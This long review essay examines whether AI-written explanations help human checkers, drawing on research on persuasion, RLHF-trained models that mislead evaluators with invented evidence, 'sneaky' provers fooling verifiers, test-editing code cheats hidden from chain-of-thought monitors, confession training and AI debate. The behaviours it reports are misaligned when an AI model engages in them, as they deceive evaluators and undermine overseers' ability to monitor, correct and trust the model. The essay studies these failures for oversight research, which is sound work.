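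In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer from that sentence alone, provided that they trust the biography and the sentence really appears in it. Highlighting works badly in another example, where an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to say that the film was terrible. The quotation is genuine, but the reader has to read the whole review to discover that it is misleading.

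Readers can easily check a judge's claim that page 40 of the file contains an inventory by turning to that page. If the judge quotes two emails to support a claim that a long correspondence shows the landlord acted in bad faith, readers would have to read the rest of the correspondence to know whether those emails are representative.

An explanation can expose an obvious mistake in a diagnosis. If an AI reports lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust it. But if it highlights a real shadow inside the lung, she still has to judge whether the shadow is cancer, which is the question she started with. The AI may also be right for a bad reason, in which case a doctor who rejects its diagnosis because of the explanation will be wrong, or at best will have to work out the answer from scratch.

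In one study that Bansal and colleagues list, people predicted dangerously low blood oxygen. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, they scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 when given an AI's predictions with explanations. The AI alone scored 0.81. The advice helped, but these scores don't show that people could pick out the AI's errors.

Some medical questions have no answer that anyone could verify at the time. Whether a treatment will work, for example, may depend on facts about the patient that neither the doctor nor the AI can observe. Fok and Weld therefore object to treating every accepted error as a failure of judgement. They would rather ask whether people rely on the AI when they can expect it to outperform them. A person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This is a fair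 point about blame, but measuring how much an acceptance is worth still requires counting all the wrong outputs people accept, including those they were sensible to accept.

### Good explanations of wrong answers

A reader who cannot verify an answer may fall back on how good the explanation seems. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how well this works. They showed 205 people AI answers to 40 questions from MMLU, 30 of them wrong. Meta's Llama 3.3 had written an explanation for each answer, right or wrong, and the researchers had discarded the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what the rating rested on:

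| The rating rested on | Share of ratings | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The explanation** | About 65% | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| **The participant's own knowledge** | 20% to 25% | 5.76 | 4.47 |

Participants who relied on the explanation trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. This is partly due to how the table groups the ratings. A participant who spotted a mistake would probably have credited her own knowledge, which leaves the first row with many people who had only the explanation to go on. But a checker without independent knowledge is in the same position, and these explanations would have helped her very little in deciding whether to accept the answer.

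Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones on easy questions, where they rated wrong answers 3.69 on average and right ones 4.98. On the hardest questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. In nearly every subject, readers trusted explanations that cited sources and statistics more than those that didn't. A citation can make an answer easier to check, as it did for Einstein's birthplace, but it may also impress a reader who never looks at the source.

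The experiment had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations raised trust in wrong answers. It also measured trust by asking participants, who might have behaved differently if they had to act on the answers.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) shows more about what arguments change, because it also includes ratings from people who saw none. The researchers took 100 common-sense questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one, and had GPT-4o argue for and against every answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer on the grounds that a bedroom is private and quiet, and against it on the grounds that people in many households share their bedrooms.

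Raters then judged how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one argument or both. Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by nearly half a point, while arguments for right answers lowered theirs by 0.26 points on questions about social situations and 0.44 on the others. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for an obvious answer.

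Subtracting the average rating of the wrong answers from that of the right ones shows how well people told them apart:

| Arguments shown | Social situations | General common sense |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| **For the answer** | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| **Against the answer** | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| **Both** | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The difference between ratings of right and wrong answers shrank whichever arguments people read, though they still rated the right answers higher on average. The ratings without arguments come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, so part of the drop could reflect a difference between the two groups of raters. People could also answer these questions well unaided, so they had little to learn from an argument and could easily be confused by one. A good argument might help more on a question that the reader cannot answer alone.

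The researchers assigned GPT-4o the positions it argued for. A model that explains its own answers might produce weaker arguments for the wrong ones, because it would have to arrive at the mistake first. These experiments therefore show how persuasive text can affect readers, but they don't measure how often an ordinary AI system misleads its users.

### AI persuasion and the persuaded panel

Volokh would choose an AI judge by whether its opinions persuade experienced readers. Language models are already very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants, most of whom discussed a British policy proposal by text with a person or an AI. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the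 change with the change among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. The debaters then had another eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance.

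The effect extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

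Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

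This is a problem for any test that treats persuasion as a sign of correctness. If a panel reacts to opinions as these participants reacted to messages, a false statement about the lease will raise an opinion's score about as much as a true one would. Publishing the opinion with the highest predicted score would then tend to favour opinions that contain many claims, true or false.

The experiments don't show that Volokh's test would fail. Agreement with a policy isn't correct or incorrect in the way a reading of a lease can be, so these results can't show how often the AI persuaded people of something wrong. The findings about accurate and inaccurate claims are also correlational, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign falsehoods to conversations. Persuaders who made more errors may have differed in other ways.

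The participants were also members of the public who chatted for a median of 14 minutes and had no case file to consult. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop would do little to help a litigant, because a panel or checker usually has to decide soon after reading.

### Knowledge, time and opposing arguments

Volokh responds to the worry about manipulation by saying that his evaluators would be retired judges with long experience of advocates. He could add that they would have the documents, more than 14 minutes, and an argument from the other side. Each of these might help, and there is some evidence about each.

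Knowledge helps readers when it bears on the answer itself. The participants in Fan and colleagues' study who relied on what they knew distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and those with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered their trust in wrong answers about three times as much as those without a degree. General familiarity with a subject seems to protect people less. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points with those who knew more. A retired judge who knows a precedent is likely to notice when an opinion misquotes it, but she may do little better than anyone else on a question of fact outside her experience. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend recording the expertise of the people who rate explanations, since an average over experts and laypeople hides this difference.

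The effect of time is harder to assess. The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when its messages were shorter and slower, which suggests that limiting the length of AI-written justifications would be sensible. But the AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared expert, and the experiment changed speed and length together. It also measured only how much people's opinions changed, not whether those who had more time per claim rejected more of the false ones.

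**Opposing arguments** have had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues tried an interface that added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People became less willing to follow its doubtful recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since doubting the AI helps only if people can then find the right answer. In the study by Palta and colleagues, people who read arguments on both sides were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read none. This result is a reason for caution about Herrewijnen and colleagues' proposal to give doctors arguments instead of a diagnosis, although doctors would have more relevant knowledge for judging the arguments than the raters had for the question about the radio.

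In both of those studies, the two sides never answered each other. An exchange may work better. Fan and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which debates between two language models enabled people to identify a model's errors, even on tasks beyond their own expertise. Fok and Weld's collected results include two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts. A fixed written rationale did not help people in one study, but an AI they could question did in the other. The studies also differed in other ways, so the questioning may not fully explain the difference in results.

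Fok and Weld's hypothesis suggests that an opponent should help a reader by pointing to something she can check, so the benefit should be small in disputes where neither side can do this. If a landlord's lawyer replies that the inventory is on page 40, the reader can check that page in a minute instead of searching the whole file. By contrast, the claim that many people share their bedrooms gives her nothing to look up, and a reply would only leave her with two plausible arguments.

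Comparing two options may help readers who cannot verify either. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) asked 99 people to evaluate headlines that language models had suggested for news articles. The models had given deliberately false reasons for some of the suggestions. Participants trusted these about as much as the others when they rated responses one at a time, but placed them lower when they ranked responses side by side. The task has no correct answer, so the result shows only that people noticed a worse explanation. Still, it supports showing Volokh's panel the rejected opinions together with the winning one.

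None of these studies gave trained evaluators a full case file and then counted the flawed opinions they accepted. This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give retired judges opinions from human and AI authors, some of which misquote the lease or leave out a binding precedent, and add an opposing brief to half of them. They could then compare how often the judges accepted flawed opinions from each kind of author, with and without an opposing brief.

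## How training changes the explanations a model gives

Developers use readers' reactions to train models, so those reactions also shape future explanations. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's outputs. Because asking them to rate every output would cost too much, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

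Suppose a model drafts four opinions in the deposit case, and the tenant should win because the landlord made no inventory. Training makes drafts that score above average more likely and the others less likely. These invented scores come from a reader who sees only the drafts and from one who also opens the file:

| Draft | Score from the draft alone | Compared with the average (0.55) | Score after opening the file | Compared with the average (0.40) |
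|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right result, clear reasons** | 0.8 | +0.25 | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| **Right result, clumsy reasons** | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| **Wrong result, cites an invented inventory** | 0.7 | +0.15 | 0.1 | −0.30 |
| **Wrong result, contradicts itself** | 0.2 | −0.35 | 0.2 | −0.20 |

Training on the first reader's scores teaches the model to argue clearly for the right result, but also to invent evidence for the wrong one. It discourages a correct opinion that reads badly. Training on the second reader's scores reinforces both correct drafts and neither of the wrong ones. The model can learn to invent evidence without intending to deceive, because invented inventories become more common when they score well.

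A sound checking program, like the one for greatest common divisors, avoids this problem.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead real readers. Earlier researchers had instructed models to mislead people or deliberately trained them to behave badly. Wen and colleagues did neither, and they call their work the first systematic study of unintended misleading behaviour.

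The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, and each problem had an average of 34 tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, they first watched people check code and found that participants wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest supplied tests.

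Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements. The models' correctness barely changed, but the evaluators' judgements did:

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
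|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, reward from similar judgements** | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Questions, reward from general preferences** | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programs** | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

One can work out from these figures where the extra approval went. If correctness stayed the same, then:

extra wrong outputs accepted = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) ÷ 2

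This gives about 14 points for the programs, so nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs. It gives 10.8 points for the first row, which is more than the whole rise in approval, so evaluators must also have accepted fewer correct answers than before, and they were wrong more often than chance.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it selective and some invented. In one response, the argument was that redirecting money to open-access journals would bring publishers more funds, and the evaluator cited its made-up statistics as a reason to agree. The model's incorrect programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the supplied tests. The untrained model's program for the same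 problem passed 58.3% of the supplied tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. A detector that read a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with the imperfect reward.

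Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so evaluators with more time might have resisted better. But the people whose judgements trained the reward model in the first row had no time limit, and the problem still occurred. The models were small by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Training against a misleading prover

Developers can also train the checker to catch errors that would otherwise earn a reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They compare their aim to that of courts, which write opinions to build trust. They call a solution legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any errors.

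OpenAI researchers trained a large model to solve grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI says people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they assessed such solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models in turn:

1. They train the verifier, a much smaller model, to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
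2. They train the large model, called the prover, in two roles. In its helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. They add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

Each solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the average for several attempts at the same problem. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if it fits the prover's role (right for the helpful role, wrong for the sneaky role) and loses the difference if it doesn't. Every other solution loses one point. For example, if four attempts score 2, 1, 0 and −3, the average is 0. If the first is right and the second wrong, the four attempts earn 2, −1, −1 and −1 in the helpful role, and −2, 1, −1 and −1 in the sneaky role.

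In its sneaky role, the prover supplies the verifier with errors that the verifier doesn't yet catch. Over successive rounds, the prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds this up to four gallons, so each flatmate's share comes to $100. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75.

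The verifier's training seems to have made the solutions easier for people to check as well. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds progressed. By the end they judged them about as well as the solutions the model had written before this training, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the two models solved 60% and 80% of problems, respectively.

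A smaller trial suggested that people also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

This training needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier to recognise correct solutions and to decide whether a solution fits the prover's role. Kirchner and colleagues therefore used school maths, where they could also count how often people accepted wrong solutions. A developer who wanted legible legal opinions would have to find cases with established answers or hope that training on maths would also make legal opinions legible, which the researchers did not test.

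The prover can game the verifier's score. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only convincingness, and the prover could reach a stage where it got fewer than one in five problems right. Including correctness in the reward prevents this during training, but the verifier may still learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of checking the maths. This was possible in the early rounds, when the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly. By the last round, the small model could hardly tell them apart. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers. Verifiers trained for more rounds generally resisted for longer, but the attacks were limited, and a stronger prover might still fool them.

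### Writing the justification separately

The legibility tax may arise because the model has to use one text both to solve the problem and to convince the checker. Kim and Lee separated these jobs by training one model, the solver, only for correctness and a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a solution that a small verifier could check.

The solver got 57.0% of problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9%. A single prover trained in much the same way as Kirchner's got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee admit that this comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because their single prover could not reason before it wrote its proof. They noticed that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

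Kim and Lee call the translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, since the translator may reach that answer by a different argument. The translator has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that its task then amounts to tricking the verifier into accepting it. In that case, a reader would depend entirely on the verifier's ability to reject the wrong answer.

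### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

A translated solution can help a reader check an answer, but it doesn't show what influenced the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that does. Suppose a model answers B when the question mentions that a Stanford professor favours B, but A when it doesn't. Their method works as follows:

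1. They run the model on both versions and record its answers.
2. Another language model, the simulator, reads the version with the professor, together with the model's reasoning and its answer B. It predicts what the model would answer without the professor.
3. If the reasoning defends B on its merits, the simulator is likely to predict B and be wrong. If the reasoning admits to following the professor, the simulator can correctly predict A.
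4. The training encourages reasoning that led to a correct prediction and discourages reasoning that led to a wrong one.

If the model produces no suitable reasoning, it rewrites its existing reasoning to mention the professor's influence, with up to ten attempts. The simulator also makes a prediction from the answer alone. Training weights each example by whether the reasoning corrected the simulator's prediction, made no difference, or misled the simulator. This applies the idea behind simulatability gain to individual cases.

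Hase and Potts measure success by how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning whether a hint swayed the answer:

score = √(share of swayed answers detected × share of unswayed answers cleared)

A monitor scores zero if it always reports influence or if it never does, even though never reporting it clears all the unswayed answers. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor detected 87% of swayed answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

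The training makes the model more open about hints, but does not teach it to ignore them. In one example, a user who had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving asked whether this was morally unacceptable and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave reasons of its own. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the action unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

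In one experiment, the method raised the score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a label calling an answer incorrect. When the researchers used ordinary variations of a question instead of hints, the simulator's accuracy improved by about two points at best. They saw no improvement on ordinary variations from training on hints, or the reverse.

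A persuasive but false explanation scores poorly under this reward because it leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. This makes the reward harder to game than human approval, but a model can still score well without describing itself more accurately. It can give more predictable answers, which explains the improvement on ordinary variations in two of the four sets of questions. It could also learn a stock admission that lets the simulator predict its answer, while the rest of its stated reasoning is still made up. The rewritten examples encourage this to some extent, because they teach the model to state an influence that the researchers have already identified.

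### Training models to confess

Developers can instead leave the original output unchanged and ask the model for a separate report on it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents this approach as an early proof of concept. The model learns to admit when it has ignored an instruction or taken a shortcut. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5 Thinking, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*.

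Ordinary training rewards a mix of objectives, including correctness, style and safety, as VentureBeat explains. A model may therefore receive a higher reward for concealing a shortcut than for admitting it. Willison (2026) quotes four of the OpenAI researchers on how confessions avoid this. The reward for a confession depends only on its honesty, and the model keeps its reward for the original task. The researchers compare this to a tip line that rewards a wrongdoer for turning himself in and lets him keep the proceeds.

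Suppose a model gets one point for a program that passes its tests, and cheats by writing code that recognises the tests. An honest confession earns a second point and a dishonest one earns nothing, so the model ends with 2 points if it admits the cheat and 1 if it denies it. If confessing also took away the first point, the model would end with 1 point either way and gain nothing by being honest.

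The calculation assumes that the grader can recognise a false confession. If the grader can't find the cheat, a report that nothing went wrong also earns a point, so the model gets 2 either way. The model could also confess to a trivial fault and leave out the serious one. The researchers hypothesise that their method will produce maximally honest confessions, and argue that models are less likely to game this reward than the one for the task. Their argument is plausible when pointing to a violation is easier than hiding it. But when the violation is hard to see, checking that a confession is complete can be as difficult as checking the original work.

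A confession also has a narrower purpose than a justification. It can reveal that the model ignored an instruction to read the whole file, but a confession that reports no violations doesn't show that the model interpreted the lease correctly.

### Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded

Counterfactual Simulation Training applies training pressure directly to the chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues advise against this, although their own experiment also did it. They warn that any such pressure may reduce a model's accuracy and encourage it to hide its intentions.

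Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and the model edits the tests so that the broken program passes. Its chain of thought says so. If a grader sees that sentence and lowers the reward, the model can improve its score either by repairing the program or by leaving out the sentence. With invented figures for 1,000 tasks, training might have both effects:

| | Tasks with cheating | Cheating mentioned in the reasoning | Transcripts that mention no cheating | Share of those that hide cheating |
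|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 100 | 80 | 920 | 2.2% |
| **After training** | 60 | 6 | 994 | 5.4% |

The model cheats less often, but a monitor that reads its chain of thought now misses 54 cases of cheating, up from 20. A developer who read only the chains of thought would believe that cheating had almost disappeared.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders. Companies have struggled to follow this policy consistently. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for failing to do so, but notes that the company's risk report relied little on monitoring the chain of thought. The article praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning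 during some of its training too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor.

Reasoning can become unreadable or unfaithful even when graders don't see it. Kirchner and colleagues trained their maths model only on final answers, and its writing became unintelligible. In preliminary experiments, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute found unfaithful reasoning in a model trained with a general penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and faithful reasoning in one trained without the penalty. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor.

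The case for the policy is that it removes one known reason for a model to disguise its reasoning. The drawback is that developers who follow it give up direct methods such as Counterfactual Simulation Training, which made some influences much easier to detect. They can still train a separate justification or confession and leave the chain of thought for monitors to read. If the product shows users only the separate text, they will read what developers trained for approval, and somebody else will have to compare it with the reasoning behind it.

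## Procedures that help a checker rely on stated reasons

People can trust a judge's opinion partly because the losing party can challenge it and a higher court can reverse it. Organisations can build similar procedures around an AI system. In the podcast interview *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested two for AI judges. One is a counterfactual test, which runs the same model again with a fact changed. The other is to have one model write an account of the case and a different model decide from that account alone.

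### Running the case again with one fact changed

In an invented example, Nora claims unemployment benefit after resigning from a warehouse job. Her employer had moved her to night shifts, which she couldn't combine with looking after her young child. People who resign get no benefit for three months unless they had a good reason and first tried to solve the problem. Her file also shows two earlier claims for benefits, which are irrelevant under the rules. An AI system refuses her claim because she never asked for a different shift.

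The agency can test this reason by adding an email in which she asks her manager for day shifts. It can also delete the two earlier claims. Language models often answer the same question differently, so the agency should run each version many times. It might get these results:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| **Original** | 90 |
| **With a request for day shifts** | 85 |
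| **Without the earlier claims** | 40 |

The system gave the missing request as its reason for refusing, but supplying the request makes little difference, and the drop of five refusals could be chance. The earlier claims matter a great deal, although the system's opinion did not mention them. Batson suggests deleting evidence in the same way when a court excludes it after everyone has seen it. A model can then decide the case without receiving that evidence, whereas people who have seen it have to try to ignore it.

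A single rerun is much less informative. At the rates in the table, one run of the original file and one run without the earlier claims would give a refusal and then an award only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). Two runs of the original file would give different results 18% of the time. The agency could fix the model's settings so that it always gives the same answer to the same text, but that answer might still depend on trivial wording. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law article, argues that the experimental results offered in support of using language models to interpret legal texts are "brittle and frequently arbitrary". The agency should therefore also reword the file in ways that shouldn't matter and see how much the refusals vary.

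Changing one fact at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the system refuses anyone who made no request or has claimed before, and both are true of Nora. Changing either fact alone still leaves her refused, so a checker has to change both to see that they matter. With ten facts that might matter, there are 1,024 combinations.

Somebody also has to think of the right fact to change. Nora may suspect something the agency would not, so it makes sense to let her ask for a few reruns herself. The number should be small because Volokh worries that litigants would search for wording that exploits a glitch.

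Even if reruns confirm that a stated reason caused the output, the reason can still be a bad one. For example, the system would be wrong to demand a written request if the rules accept a conversation.

### Deciding from a written account

In Batson's other procedure, one model, the writer, reads the whole file and sets out the facts. A second model, the decider, sees only the writer's text. If the writer leaves out Nora's earlier claims, the decider can't use them against her. People can read everything that passes between the two models, even though they don't know how either one works internally.

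Batson concedes that bias can still get through. If the writer is biased against Texans, he says, it may describe the facts in a less flattering way, and the decider could pick up on that. In Nora's case, the writer might produce either of these accounts:

- Her employer moved her to night shifts. She resigned nine days later. The file contains no request for a different shift.
- Nine days after a routine change to her shifts, she walked out without even asking for a different one.

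Neither account mentions the earlier claims, and a checker who compared both accounts with the file would find no false date or event. Yet the decider may well refuse Nora more often after reading the second. The writer can also slant an account by leaving things out. For example, the employer may have just turned down a colleague who asked for day shifts, which would explain why Nora didn't ask. A checker can only discover this omission by reading the file, which the account was supposed to save her from doing.

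*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much presentation can sway people. Each of the 369 participants read an AI-written exchange about a detective story, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a manipulative technique, such as jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. The technique moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the culprit.

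The figure is probably higher than for ordinary slanted writing, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language models. Some techniques also changed more than the wording, such as the longer arguments, which contained an additional reason. But the evidence in the story stayed the same, and the participants had read a reply from the other side.

Combining Batson's two procedures would expose some of this bias. The agency could have the writer produce one set of accounts from the full file and another from the file without the earlier claims, tell it not to mention those claims in either set, and give both sets to the decider. If the decider refuses Nora more often on the accounts from the full file, the earlier claims are influencing it through the writer's choice of words and facts. The agency could then swap individual sentences to find which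 ones are responsible.

### Debate between two models

An opponent with access to the file could have told the decider about the colleague. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the checker this kind of help. Two equally capable AI systems, both trained to win, argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The debaters break their disagreement down into smaller and smaller questions until they reach one the judge can answer directly.

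A model arguing for Nora might make three points: her employer changed her shifts, she could not find childcare at night, and she tried to solve the problem before resigning. Its opponent disputes the last point. When the first model cites two calls in Nora's phone records, the opponent replies that she was calling the payroll office, not her manager, so the judge only has to look up one phone number.

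If the number is the manager's, the judge has some reason to accept the other two points without checking them, because an opponent that could have won by attacking them would have done so. This reasoning assumes that the opponent is trying to win and can find the weakest point.

Debate could in theory make very long arguments checkable. If the two sides disagree about a 1,000-step argument, the opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. Ten rounds are enough to reach a single step, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a million steps would take only 20 rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an extremely long time. They had tested debate only on images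 of handwritten digits, and wrote that finding out whether it works with human judges would take much more research.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports such a comparison for claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made another with ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Their debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each wrote three short arguments. In both experiments, people gave their answers before and after reading:

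| Topics | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19** | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| **Science and technology** | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

People improved after debates in both experiments and got slightly worse with an adviser. The COVID-19 result is more convincing because the ten-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the people who read debates happened to start well below 50%, which left them more room to improve, and they finished only about eight points above it. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point difference in final scores could be chance. The adviser also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

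Debate helps language-model judges less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the other models changed little, and Google's small Gemma model got much worse. The strong models often knew the right answer already, so debate could mostly just confuse them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits earlier experiments, in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see.

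Debate can also help when the judge sees everything, if the critic is good enough. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models solved programming and logic problems, a critic said whether each solution was right, and weaker models acted as judges. Debate beat a single adviser for three of the five model pairs tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them.

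Where debate worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. If a system is right 80% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct outputs and 60% of its wrong ones, then 86% of the accepted outputs are correct. Accepting only 50% of the wrong ones would raise that share to 88%.

Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to a single independent critique. The weakest judges may do better when advisers collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two advisers work through their differences step by step and try to agree. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better than with a debate, but stronger judges did about 3 points worse.

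*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in training, the use it was designed for. A Google model was trained to solve maths problems and rewarded when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The judge remained reliable for much longer with a critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when a program rewarded only correct answers.

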